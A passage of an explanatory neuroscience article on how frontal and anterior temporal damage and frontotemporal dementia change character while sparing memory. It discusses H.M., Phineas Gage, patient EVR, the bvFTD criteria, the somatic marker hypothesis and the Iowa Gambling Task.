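# Character change with intact memory after frontal lobe damage and frontotemporal dementia

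## Memory, character and the parts of the brain behind them

Damage to the frontal lobes, or to the front ends of the temporal lobes, can change what a person values and how they treat others while much of their memory survives. Doctors see such changes after some head injuries and ruptured blood vessels, and in frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases in which cells in those lobes gradually die. Damage to the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, impairs memory but leaves character largely unchanged.

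Henry Molaison, the patient known in research papers as H.M., could not recognize neighbors he had met after his brain operation in 1953. He stayed courteous and often apologized for forgetting the names of people he had just met. The first signs of behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) are changes in conduct, empathy and motivation. In the early years of the disease, a person may know every relative's name and recall last week's visit, but no longer care about the family. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Johnen and Bertoux, 2019) describes patients who stay indifferent even when a clinician tells them directly how their behavior has affected the people at home.

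Real patients are messier than this. Molaison's surgeon took out more than the hippocampus, and many people with bvFTD do badly on memory tests.

### Kinds of memory, and the case of Henry Molaison

Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past, such as a wedding or this morning's phone call. Semantic memory is general knowledge of facts, words, people and concepts. For example, most people know that Paris is the capital of France but not when they learned it. Procedural memory is memory for skills and habits, which people can use without conscious recollection. *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Dementia* links it mainly to the striatum and cerebellum, which lie outside the hippocampal system.

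Molaison was 27 when the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes to control severe epilepsy. The seizures became much rarer. But *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that from then on he could hold new information for only about 30 seconds. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, report that after spending weekdays at a rehabilitation center for six months, he could not describe the place, the job or the route there. His IQ was 104 shortly before surgery and 118 in 1962, when he scored 64 on a matching memory scale.

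Patient H.M. had hippocampal amnesia, a severe loss of episodic memory after damage to both hippocampi, with intelligence largely spared. His procedural learning survived. When he practiced tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, his errors fell over three days, although he remembered nothing of the sessions. His semantic memory still held the vocabulary he had learned before his operation in 1953, but he added very little to it afterwards, with some odd exceptions. For example, he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he moved into five years after the operation, presumably because he had walked through it thousands of times.

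How much of his earlier life he could relive is less clear. Milner and her colleagues thought that he recalled his school years and early jobs normally. Decades later, Suzanne Corkin, the neuroscientist who worked with him longest, could not get him to describe a single event involving his mother or father that had happened at a specific time and place. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) supports Corkin's finding and reports that most researchers now accept that damage to both hippocampi impairs vivid recall of the distant past as well as the recent past, though some still dispute it.

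### Character, mood and intelligence

Character means a person's lasting dispositions to feel, value, choose and treat others in certain ways. Mood is temporary, and Molaison's moods passed unusually fast. In 1966, after visiting his mother in the hospital three times within a week, he felt uneasy on the drive to Boston. He suspected that something was wrong with one of his parents but could not say which. By the next day he had lost both the unease and any idea that there had been an illness. His readiness to worry about a parent arguably lasted. One evening after his father's death, he stormed out of the house because some of his guns were missing. Once they were back in his room, he returned to what Milner and colleagues call his usual even temper.

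Intelligence is also distinct from character, because it is an ability to solve problems and doesn't determine which ones a person thinks are worth solving. In an interview for PBS's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember*, Corkin said that Henry Molaison had an above-average IQ and was free of anxiety and depression, but neither fact shows whether he was kind.

The evidence of H.M.'s kindness is mostly anecdotal, but there is a good deal of it. The 1968 follow-up found that he had not lost "any of the social graces he acquired in his youth." When he walked with Corkin across the MIT campus, he would cup her elbow to guide her. She said he had a conscience and held himself to high moral standards. He had once dreamed of being a neurosurgeon, but explained that he could not have done it because blood might spurt onto his glasses and make him injure the patient. He said he was glad that Scoville's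 research had helped other people. In MIT's *An unforgettable life*, an article about her book on him, Corkin says that he had a sense of self and values. She knew him only after the operation, so she could not compare him with how he had been before it.

Some people with amnesia also show changes in character. Molaison rarely mentioned hunger, did not report pain and showed no apparent sexual interest, perhaps because Scoville had also removed the amygdala, a neighboring structure important for emotion, on both sides. *Memory as Social Glue* describes another amnesic man, K.C., who was an extroverted thrill-seeker before his motorcycle accident and polite, cooperative and friendly but reserved after it. His injuries were widespread, so the loss of his hippocampi may not have caused the change.

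### Where the regions lie

The temporal lobes run along the sides of the head. The hippocampus, a curved structure, sits on the inner side of each. The anterior temporal lobes are the front ends, behind the temples, and matter most for semantic memory. The right anterior temporal lobe has a special role in socioemotional knowledge, which is semantic memory of people, emotional expressions, social concepts and norms.

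The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above and between the eye sockets. Researchers link it to valuing options and to guiding choice by emotion. It has no clear anatomical border, so two studies of "vmPFC patients" may involve somewhat different damage. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is higher and farther to the side, behind the upper forehead. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* (Rubin, Schwarb and colleagues, 2017) describes its role in working memory (keeping information in mind for a few seconds) and in steering and checking the retrieval of older memories. A patient can therefore fail a memory test because the search goes badly, even if the brain has stored the event. The insula, a patch of cortex hidden in the fold where the frontal and temporal lobes meet, helps a person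 sense the state of the body.

None of these regions works alone. Three bundles of nerve fibers connect the hippocampus with the vmPFC, and an injury at one end can cut them. vmPFC damage usually results from a ruptured aneurysm, a burst bulge in an artery. Surgeons often close the aneurysm with a metal clip that can rule out an MRI scan, making it harder to tell what else the bleeding destroyed. Rubin and colleagues argue against assigning memory to the hippocampus and decision-making to the prefrontal cortex at all, since each region contributes to both. This is a fair point, but a patient with damage to one region can still lose one ability far more than the other.

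### Fixed lesions and spreading disease

A wound, a stroke or an operation destroys tissue once. Molaison belongs here, as does Phineas Gage, the man whose frontal lobe an iron rod pierced in 1848. After an initial period of recovery such damage stays roughly where it is, and so does its effect on character. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, a systematic review, covers a group of 44 young adults with severe head injuries. Clinicians judged that 70 percent of them had changed in personality at two years, and the rate was almost the same at seven. (Many of the studies in the review are about this small or smaller.)

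In bvFTD, degeneration begins in the frontal lobes, the insula and the anterior temporal lobes, then spreads. In *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011) studied 176 patients whose disease had been confirmed by autopsy. Symptoms began at 58 on average, and death followed about eight years later. In *Fourteen years later*, Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025) reported a median survival of 10.4 years from the first symptom in an Australian group of 110 patients. Different dementias also come to look more alike as they advance. A memory score therefore means little unless we know how long the patient had been ill when tested, and finding out whether character fails before memory requires studying patients early in the disease.

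The behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) accounts for half or more of cases. In two other variants, language fails first. Patients with the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia lose the meanings of words, while in the nonfluent variant speech becomes effortful and ungrammatical. The right temporal variant, also called semantic behavioral-variant FTD, begins mainly in the right anterior temporal lobe. The underlying process, frontotemporal lobar degeneration, usually involves clumps of one of three proteins (tau, TDP-43 or, less often, FUS). As of 2019, no method could identify the protein in a living patient (Johnen and Bertoux, 2019).

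### The 2011 criteria for bvFTD

With no such test, doctors diagnose bvFTD from conduct, cognition and brain scans. They still mostly use the criteria that Rascovsky and an international consortium published in 2011. The patient must be getting worse over time, and must show at least three of six features, persistently or repeatedly:

- disinhibition, meaning socially inappropriate behavior, lost manners or rash acts
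- apathy or inertia
- loss of sympathy or empathy, seen in a weaker response to other people's needs and feelings or in less personal warmth
- repetitive or compulsive behavior, which can be a simple movement, a ritual or a stock phrase
- changes in eating, such as new food preferences, bingeing or putting inedible things in the mouth
- poor performance on executive tasks (planning, switching, holding back a response) with relative sparing of episodic memory and of visuospatial skills

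The first four features must appear early, generally within three years. Three features make the diagnosis "possible." It becomes "probable" if the patient also copes less well with daily life and a scan shows shrinkage or reduced activity in the frontal or anterior temporal lobes, and "definite" with tissue evidence or a known disease-causing mutation. Anterior temporal shrinkage is enough to meet the scan requirement, so a patient with the right temporal variant can also meet the criteria for bvFTD, and some studies of bvFTD probably include these patients.

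Any three features are enough for a diagnosis, so a patient with poor memory can qualify on conduct alone. But a patient who qualifies through the sixth feature is diagnosed partly because their memory held up, so citing that patient as evidence that bvFTD spares memory would be circular.

Rascovsky and colleagues were able to score 137 autopsy-confirmed cases against both the new criteria for possible bvFTD and the 1998 criteria, which required all five core features. Of these cases, 86 percent met the new criteria and 53 percent met the old ones. Most of the patients missed by the new criteria had marked memory impairment. The raters knew what they were rating, and because every case had the disease, the figures do not measure how often the criteria wrongly include people who have something else.

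The sixth feature has since performed poorly as a criterion. Of the 110 patients studied by Piguet and colleagues, only 16 met this cognitive criterion in full, while 89 percent showed apathy and 83 percent loss of empathy (the paper's abstract gives 89 for both). The researchers propose deleting both sparing requirements. Diagnosis also remains difficult. Of the 27 patients in their sample whose brains pathologists examined after death, eight had Alzheimer's pathology instead of frontotemporal degeneration. bvFTD can also be confused with psychiatric illness. Johnen and Bertoux report that about half of people with bvFTD have an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, often depression. Apathetic patients with bvFTD seldom complain of low mood or seem to suffer from it, which can help distinguish them from people with depression.

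### How researchers measure a change of character

Patients with bvFTD often do not notice that they have changed, so researchers use informant ratings, in which a relative or close friend scores the patient's traits as they are now or were before the illness.

*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) describes the Iowa Scales of Personality Change, a set of 30 scales on which a relative rates the patient. Twenty-six cover traits that tend to change after vmPFC damage, such as irritability, insensitivity and poor judgment. The other four (frugality, vanity, manipulativeness and hard-driving "type A" behavior) have no known link to brain damage, so a relative who also reports large changes on these may be marking everything as worse. For each trait, the relative gives one rating for "before" and one for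 "now" on a seven-point scale, with example statements to anchor the points. The change score is the "now" rating minus the "before" rating, and runs from −6 to +6.

Plain subtraction has a flaw, because someone who was already at 6 can rise by only one point. *Longitudinal behavioral and neuropsychiatric changes and their MRI correlates*, a study of people who carry frontotemporal dementia mutations, corrects for this. It fits a regression line to the group that predicts the current rating, N, from the earlier rating, B, as a + bB. The score is N − (a + bB), in standard-deviation units. A score of zero means that the person's current rating is where the group's line predicts, though it may still have changed from the earlier one.

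On the narrower Interpersonal Adjectives Scale, an informant rates how well each adjective in a list describes the patient. The ratings place the patient on a circle with two axes, dominant to submissive and warm to cold. Researchers can compare ratings for the past and the present to see, for instance, whether a warm person has become cold.

This evidence depends on the relative's memory and fairness. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, compared self-ratings with caregivers' ratings in 79 pairs at a memory clinic and found only moderate agreement (correlations of 0.43 for openness and 0.49 for agreeableness). This may be partly because informants often describe the person before the disease, while patients may describe themselves today. Ratings also differ with the informant's sex. Among 1,411 people with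 frontotemporal syndromes in *Female Informants are associated with higher CDR PLUS NACC‐FTLD scores*, severity scores were 0.41 points higher when the informant was a woman. Women may exaggerate, men may play symptoms down, or women may see more of the patient's day. A husband or wife who has put up with years of coldness may also remember the earlier years as warmer than they were.

The date chosen to represent "before" the illness can also be wrong. The mutation study used five years before each visit. That suits people who are still well, but the patients of Piguet and colleagues had been ill for 4.4 years on average when they first came to the clinic, and some for more than eleven. For many of them, a rating of five years earlier would describe someone who was already ill.

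Relatives' ratings describe a patient's behaviour but do not explain its cause. When McCormick and colleagues gave the Iowa Scales to relatives of five men with hippocampal amnesia, the relatives reported that the men had become more easily overwhelmed and more dependent, and showed less initiative. The researchers suggest that a man with amnesia may start nothing because he cannot remember what he meant to start, whereas after vmPFC damage the motivation itself may be weak. A relative would see the same inactivity in both cases.

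## What the record of Phineas Gage shows

Most of what we know about Phineas Gage comes from one country doctor, John Martyn Harlow, who treated him in Vermont in 1848 and wrote about him again twenty years later, after Gage had died. Nobody rated Gage's character on a scale before or after his injury.

### The accident and Harlow's first report

Gage was the 25-year-old foreman of a gang blasting rock for a railroad near the village of Cavendish. On September 13, 1848, he was packing powder into a drilled hole with a tamping iron when a spark set off the charge. The iron, a rod 3 feet 7 inches long that weighed 13¼ pounds, entered his left cheek point first, passed behind the eye and came out through the top of his head. He spoke within minutes, rode three-quarters of a mile to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart, then climbed a long flight of stairs with a little help.

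Two days later he became delirious, and the wound was soon badly infected. By late September he was close to a coma and his friends had a coffin ready. Harlow opened an abscess, which released about eight ounces of pus, and Gage slowly improved. Ten weeks after the accident he went home to Lebanon, New Hampshire.

Harlow's letter to a Boston medical journal, dated November 27, 1848, is about the wound and its treatment, with only a few remarks on Gage's conduct. Gage was "very childish" on October 20. He would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old riverbed, and in November his friends could not keep him indoors. Harlow put off discussing the "mental manifestations" until a later paper.

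### What Harlow added in 1868

Harlow's later paper, *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, was an address to the Massachusetts Medical Society in June 1868. In it, he described Gage at a visit in April 1849, seven months after the injury. The contractors had once thought Gage their most efficient and capable foreman, but they would not give him his job back. He now swore grossly at times, showed little deference to other people and resented any advice that went against his wishes. He made one plan after another and dropped them all. His friends said he was "no longer Gage."

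The passage is just under 200 words, and only about half describe Gage after the injury. It contains no specific incident, such as a quarrel, a theft or an act of cruelty. His friends' remark comes right after a sentence about how persistently he used to carry out his plans, so they may have missed his drive as a foreman more than his kindness. Harlow also wrote that Gage became very fond of children, horses and dogs.

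Another doctor, the Harvard surgeon Henry Bigelow, reached a different conclusion. He observed Gage for eight or nine weeks, about a year after the accident, and declared him recovered in body and mind. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, points out that each doctor held a theory that the case could support or undermine. Harlow was inclined toward phrenology, the belief that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, while Bigelow rejected the idea that such faculties have separate locations. Gage may also have improved between the two examinations. Years later Bigelow remembered him as "shrewd and intelligent," and Harlow had used the word "shrewd" to describe Gage before the accident.

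The contractors' refusal to take Gage back is the best evidence of a real change, because they had no theory of the brain to defend. But Harlow is the only source for the refusal, and the contractors might have hesitated anyway to give a blasting job to a man with one working eye and a soft, pulsing gap in his skull. Schleim suggests that the shock of the accident, the infection, the disfigurement and anger at losing the job could all have affected how Gage behaved. Losing the job cannot explain how the change began, since Harlow had noted Gage's childishness six months earlier.

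### Where the iron went

No one examined Gage's brain after his death. His family gave Harlow the skull, and every later estimate of the injury starts from the skull's holes and cracks. Harlow thought the iron had destroyed the front of the left half of the brain and spared the right half, but Bigelow thought it had reached the right side too.

Damasio, Grabowski and colleagues (1994), in *The Return of Phineas Gage*, reached a conclusion closer to Bigelow's. They measured the skull from X-rays, plotted a path for the iron and laid it over a scan of one healthy person. They concluded that the iron had damaged the prefrontal cortex on both sides, in a pattern they knew from modern patients who make poor decisions and process emotion abnormally.

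Peter Ratiu and his colleagues had a better picture of the skull, a thin-slice CT scan from 2001. In *The tale of Phineas Gage, digitally remastered* (2004), they argued that the injury was confined to the left frontal lobe. The gap in the base of the skull is only about half as wide as the iron, so they proposed that the skull hinged open as the iron went through and that soft tissue then pulled it shut. They also reasoned that the iron must have missed the large vein along the midline, because tearing it would almost certainly have killed Gage, though Harlow was sure that the iron had torn it. They too used a single healthy brain as a stand-in for Gage's.

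Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, fitted brain scans of 110 right-handed men aged 25 to 36 into the same scan of the skull. They generated many paths for the iron consistent with the damage to the bone and used the one nearest the average, which stayed on the left side of the brain. On average, it crossed 4 percent of the cortex and 11 percent of the white matter, the nerve fibers that connect regions of the brain. Gage's injury disrupted the brain's overall network no more than the average of 500 simulated injuries of similar size elsewhere in the cortex.

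This result depends partly on whether Gage's mouth was open. If it was closed, the path has to lean farther to the right to fit the bones. Van Horn and colleagues assumed it was open because they took Gage to be speaking to his men at that moment. In both his letter of 1848 and his address of 1868, Harlow described Gage turning to look at the men but did not mention speech.

If the iron did stay on the left, Gage is an odd founding case for research on the vmPFC. In the 2012 model, it passed through about 91 percent of a group of grooves on the underside of the left frontal lobe, but less than 1 percent of the straight gyrus, a strip beside the midline that researchers usually count as part of the vmPFC. The true damage was probably greater, because splinters of bone, bleeding and the abscess must have destroyed tissue that the iron missed. Nobody can work out how much from a skull.

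The iron also cut connections between brain regions. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* combines the 2001 scan with fiber maps from 129 healthy adults. It estimates that Gage lost 43 percent of the left uncinate fasciculus, which joins the underside of the frontal lobe to the anterior temporal lobe, and none of the right one. The three left-only reconstructions use better data than the 1994 study, but they all rely on the same scan, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

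### Coach driving and the case for recovery

Harlow lost touch with Gage and learned about his later life only from 1866 on, by writing to Gage's mother and her son-in-law. After the contractors turned him down, Gage exhibited himself in New England towns and at Barnum's American Museum in New York. In 1851 he took a job at a livery stable in Hanover, New Hampshire, and stayed for about a year and a half. He then went to Chile, where he looked after horses and often drove a six-horse coach in the area of Valparaiso and Santiago. When his health failed he joined his family in San Francisco. He began to have seizures in February 1860 and died that May. (Harlow gives the year as 1861, but the burial records settle it.)

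The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena argue that Gage made a "social recovery" in these years, a case Macmillan sets out in *Psychosocial Adaptation*, a University of Akron page. Coaches left Valparaiso at 4 a.m. for a 13-hour, 110-mile journey. The driver had to have the horses ready, load the luggage, collect the fares and keep the passengers comfortable. Macmillan compares this routine with the programs that the Soviet neuropsychologist Aleksandr Luria designed for soldiers with brain wounds, in which outside cues guided a patient's behavior until he could direct it himself. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who lived in Valparaiso in 1858 and 1859, said he knew Gage well and that there was "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties." Gage also looks well dressed and self-assured in two photographic portraits taken after the accident. Jack and Beverly Wilgus, who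 owned one of the portraits at the time, identified him in 2008 by matching his scars and the writing on the iron.

All this is good evidence that Gage was not the drunken drifter of many retellings, because a coach line is unlikely to have kept such a man for years. How long he spent in Chile is uncertain. Harlow wrote that Gage left New England in August 1852, but in a note dated August 1854 Gage apparently asks for his iron to be given to a relative. If he was still in New England when he wrote it, he spent closer to five years in Chile than seven.

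This record is much weaker evidence that Gage's old character came back. The list of his duties was inferred from an 1860 advertisement for the route, and nobody who watched him drive left a description. In the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*, Macmillan concedes that we know nothing about the quality of Gage's work. Trevitt had not known Gage before the accident, and his remark survives only because another doctor wrote it down. Trevitt may also have meant Gage's intelligence rather than his manners. A portrait shows only how Gage presented himself for one sitting.

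Macmillan's own comparison case suggests a more limited recovery. A woman injured the underside of both frontal lobes at 17 and behaved without restraint for the next ten years. Her behaviour improved when she began living with a man who wrote out her daily tasks in a fixed order. Nineteen years after her accident she could care for herself, do housework and shop, but she was still childish and mildly irritable, and her memory was still impaired. Gage may likewise have learned to do a structured job without regaining the character his contractors had known. Lasting change is common after severe head injury, as the follow-up of 44 young adults found.

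Macmillan has sometimes gone further, telling Michigan Public in 2017 that the change in personality did not last much longer than two or three years. That is about when Gage began working at the stable, but no one is known to have described his temper at the time. In BrightBytes' *More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident*, Macmillan calls his argument "frankly speculative," which seems fairer. The end of Gage's life doesn't settle the matter either. His mother reported that he kept changing jobs and found fault with each. Macmillan dates this restlessness to the seizures, but Harlow mentions Gage's quick departure from a farm job in Santa Clara before mentioning the first seizure.

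### How textbooks and articles tell the story

Richard Griggs, a psychologist at the University of Florida, checked 23 recent introductory textbooks and found Gage in 21 of them. According to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage*, only four mentioned his work in Chile and only three mentioned his mental recovery. Schleim summarizes the same survey more favorably, reporting that the books were generally accurate and that about half covered Gage's later history.

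Schleim also assessed 25 journal articles published between 1994 and 2020. Twenty-three described a change of personality, and 13 gave Gage traits resembling psychopathy, such as frequent lying or violence. Only four mentioned that he found new work and had a fairly stable life. Macmillan traced some of the added traits to descriptions of lobotomy patients. Later writers transferred those patients' slovenliness and altered sexual behavior to Gage. Harlow does not mention sexual conduct or drinking.

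Popular accounts have since emphasized Gage's recovery. Science History Institute's *Everything You Know About Phineas Gage Is Wrong* (2023) presents him as an amazing example of resilience, but one doctor's remark and a coach timetable are weak evidence for that.

No new eyewitness document seems to have turned up since 2020, and recent work is about how people use the old ones. In a June 2025 essay excerpted in Bunk's *How the ‘Myth of Phineas Gage’ Affects Brain Injury Survivors*, Ben Platts-Mills argues that the diagnosis of social "disinhibition" relies too heavily on weak evidence about Gage. Brain injury survivors sometimes struggle on tests of attention and motor control, but he found little evidence linking those results to changes in social behavior.

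### Memory and the invented tales

Nearly all the direct evidence that Gage's memory survived comes from the first five weeks. On the night of the accident he named his friends in Lebanon and said where they lived. The next morning he recognized his mother and uncle and asked who was foreman in his pit. On October 11 Harlow asked how long ago the injury happened, and Gage answered, "four weeks this afternoon, at 4½ o'clock," which was exactly right. He could also explain how the accident happened and how he reached the house. The 1848 letter calls his memory "as perfect as ever" and, in the same sentence, notes that he misjudged size and money.

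Two other entries in the 1868 version fit the later story even better, and neither is in the 1848 letter. In the first, Gage could remember his visitors and recent incidents on September 24, whereas the letter describes him as semi-comatose from about September 23 until October 3. In the second, dated October 15, he correctly remembered events before and since the injury but was capricious, childish and obstinate. Harlow presented both entries as part of his record from the time, and they may well be accurate. But by 1868 he thought Gage's mind had radically changed, and he was choosing which notes to print.

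Other witnesses noticed small lapses. In August 1849 Gage's mother told a doctor that her son's memory seemed somewhat impaired, though not enough for a stranger to notice. Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* quotes Edward Williams, the first doctor to reach Gage. Williams found Gage rational except on one occasion, when Gage kept calling him "John Kirwin."

Gage's mother also told Harlow that Gage used to entertain his young nephews and nieces with made-up stories of his amazing feats and narrow escapes. This could be confabulation, in which a person produces false memories and believes them, but nothing in Harlow's account suggests that Gage believed the stories, and many people with sound memories tell children tall tales. Harlow does not say whether Gage told such stories before 1848.

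Harlow reported that Gage's intellect had changed as well as his character. He called Gage a child in intellectual capacity and judged his intellectual faculties "decidedly impaired," though nothing like dementia. Later writers often mention Gage's good memory and changed personality but play down his intellectual impairment. For example, *Shadows of the mind*, a 2024 history of brain injury, describes his mental abilities as only slightly affected, his memory as apparently spared, and his change of personality as striking.

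Gage's case is evidence that a man with a severe injury to the left frontal lobe could know the date, recognize his family and recount his own accident, and still seem so changed within seven months that his employers would not take him back. The record cannot show how well he would have done on a memory test, which part of the damage changed him or whether the change lasted. Answering those questions requires patients whom researchers can scan, test and follow for years.

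## How ventromedial prefrontal damage changes choice and conduct

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, then at the University of Iowa, reported that a man they called EVR had lost his judgment although his intelligence was intact. They had tested and scanned him, which nobody had done with Phineas Gage.

### Patient EVR

EVR was an accountant with a family and a reputation for good sense. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumor from beneath his frontal lobes, and he was left with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Employers then let him go because he was unreliable and disorganized. He went bankrupt after an ill-advised business venture. His long marriage broke up, and he soon began a short-lived relationship with a partner whom *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) calls "disreputable." Eventually he had to move in with his parents.

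He also had trouble with small decisions, and choosing where to eat could take hours. He would compare the restaurants' menus, seating and management, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still not choose.

On nearly every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function, EVR did as well as healthy people or better. His intelligence scores were so high that he was suspected of faking. Scans showed normal tissue outside the damaged area, and his behavior had been the same for eight years. Eslinger and Damasio did not see these problems in patients whose damage was higher up or farther to the side in the frontal lobes.

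Standard tests can miss many deficits, though. *Assessing the elusive cognitive deficits associated with ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Cato, Delis et al., 2004) describes C.D., who had an exemplary academic and military record until a penetrating head injury at 26. The injury damaged his vmPFC on both sides, more on the left, and his working and social life changed dramatically. His verbal IQ was 119, and most of his other scores were average to superior. But he did very badly when the researchers counted his errors on complex tests of executive function and memory. He seemed to be sacrificing accuracy for speed. Despite his high scores, EVR may likewise have had problems that his tests did not measure.

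### What patients know about social life

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR still knew how people expect each other to behave. They gave him social predicaments and asked him to suggest ways out, foresee the consequences of various acts, plan the steps toward a goal and reason about moral conflicts. He did at least as well as healthy people. In *Descartes' Error*, where EVR appears as "Elliot," Damasio recalls him listing plenty of sensible options and then saying that he still wouldn't know what to do.

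EVR was a single case, and groups of patients have done worse. Schneider and Koenigs cite a 2017 experiment in which participants described how they would handle situations such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay. Patients with vmPFC damage came up with fewer workable answers than the comparison groups.

A 2005 study, *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, compared 20 patients with vmPFC damage, nine with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy volunteers. Most of the patients were Vietnam veterans with penetrating head wounds. Participants took a shortened four-part test of social intelligence, made up mostly of cartoons and drawings. The vmPFC group did worse than the volunteers at matching faces, gestures and postures that express the same feeling, and at choosing the missing panel of a cartoon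 story. Out of 37 points, the volunteers averaged 24.6 and the ten patients with damage on both sides averaged 17.8, while guessing would earn about 11. Patients with lower scores also tended to get worse behavior ratings from the research assistant who tested them.

The vmPFC group had no significant difficulty with the other two parts, which involved judging what a phrase means in different social settings and predicting what the characters in a cartoon would do next. Saver and Damasio had given EVR only the prediction part, and he scored in the normal range. His result therefore fits the group's, and the two studies disagree less than they first appear to.

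"Social knowledge" may also be the wrong name for what these patients lacked. In experiments that Schneider and Koenigs describe, vmPFC patients looked less at the eyes when judging the emotion in a face, and they did better once the researchers told them to look there. The instruction would presumably have helped little if they no longer knew what fear or anger looks like, so they must have kept a fair amount of that knowledge.

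### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation of how EVR could reason so well and live so badly is the somatic marker hypothesis. "Somatic" means bodily. The hypothesis has four steps:

1. An act turns out well or badly, and the body reacts, for example with sweating or a tightening stomach.
2. The vmPFC links that bodily state to the kind of situation that led to it.
3. When the person later considers a similar act, the vmPFC reactivates the state, or the brain's representation of it, before anything has happened.
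4. The resulting feeling marks the option as good or bad, so the person can drop the worst options early and reason about the few that remain.

Suppose an unreliable acquaintance proposes a business deal. Most people feel uneasy at the thought of losing their savings, and the unease makes them hesitate. On Damasio's account, EVR could explain why the deal was risky, but the thought of losing the money would not trouble him. He could still be upset when he lost it. The account also fits his trouble choosing restaurants, because without a feeling for or against any of them he had no reason to stop comparing.

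The hypothesis therefore predicts that vmPFC patients will react to a loss but not to the prospect of one. Researchers usually test this with skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. In an early study, vmPFC patients had weaker responses than other people to emotionally charged pictures. This result shows some blunting of emotion, but the task involved no decision.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

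In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues introduced a card game to imitate the uncertainty of real decisions. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Nobody tells the player how long the game will last. Every card pays something, and some cards also impose a loss. In the original version, ten cards from each deck gave these results:

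| Deck | Gain per card | Total gain | Losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | five, totaling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | five, totaling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much as C and D, and the first loss in deck B does not come until the ninth card. Healthy players usually sample all four decks and then move toward C and D. Patients with vmPFC damage keep returning to A and B.

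In 1997 Bechara and colleagues recorded skin conductance while ten healthy people and six vmPFC patients played, and stopped the game at intervals to ask the players what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to favor the good decks, and to sweat slightly when about to draw from a bad one, before they could say which decks were which. The patients never developed this anticipatory sweating. In an earlier experiment by the same group, vmPFC patients had sweated after winning or losing money, as the hypothesis predicts.

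Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the healthy players knew more than the 1997 questions had revealed. Bechara's team had asked them only general questions about what they knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland had 20 healthy people play and asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. When these players chose well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge to explain the choice. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. If players already know which decks are better, an unconscious bodily signal isn't needed to explain why they choose them.

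Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis does not require the signal to be unconscious. They added that three of the six patients in the 1997 experiment had worked out which decks were bad and went on choosing them anyway, so knowledge alone was not enough to guide their choices.

I think most readers would conclude that Maia and McClelland were right about the healthy players, and the claim that people choose well before they know why has lost most of its support.

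 The three patients who knew and still chose badly are harder to explain away, though three is a very small number.

In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a simpler explanation of the patients' play. The bad decks start with a run of gains, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to reverse that preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the large losses came early, vmPFC patients played about as well as healthy people, while patients with dorsolateral damage still did poorly. This suggests that vmPFC patients can take losses into account but are slow to give up a preference once it is no longer rewarded.

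Berlin, Rolls and Kischka (2004), in *Impulsivity, time perception, emotion and reinforcement sensitivity in patients with orbitofrontal cortex lesions*, tested 23 patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on the underside of the frontal lobes and overlaps the vmPFC. Participants had to learn that choosing one of two patterns on a screen usually won money, then switch when the patterns swapped roles. The orbitofrontal patients did worse than both healthy people and 20 patients with other prefrontal damage.

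The somatic marker hypothesis also leaves some symptoms unexplained. Schneider and Koenigs point out that some vmPFC patients confabulate and that many become angrier and more irritable. A missing warning signal might explain patients' risky choices, but it does not readily explain their anger.

### Unstable preferences and delayed rewards

Many researchers now describe the effect of vmPFC damage as a problem with assigning value. A person who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also prefer apples to plums. Patients with vmPFC damage break this rule more often than other people, even in simple choices between foods, colors or famous people. In another experiment, they kept choosing foods they had just eaten their fill of. So when a patient seems to have acquired new values, the change may partly be that the patient's values have become less stable, which would fit both EVR's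 hours of indecision and his rash investments.

A reward's present value also falls as the wait for it grows, which is called delay discounting. A common formula is V = A / (1 + kD), where V is the present value, A the amount, D the delay in days and k the person's rate of discounting. Suppose two people with made-up discount rates can each choose between $40 today and $100 in 60 days. For the person with k = 0.01, the $100 is worth 100 / 1.6, or $62.50, so it makes sense to wait. For the person with k = 0.05, it is worth 100 / 4, or $25, so it makes sense to take the $40.

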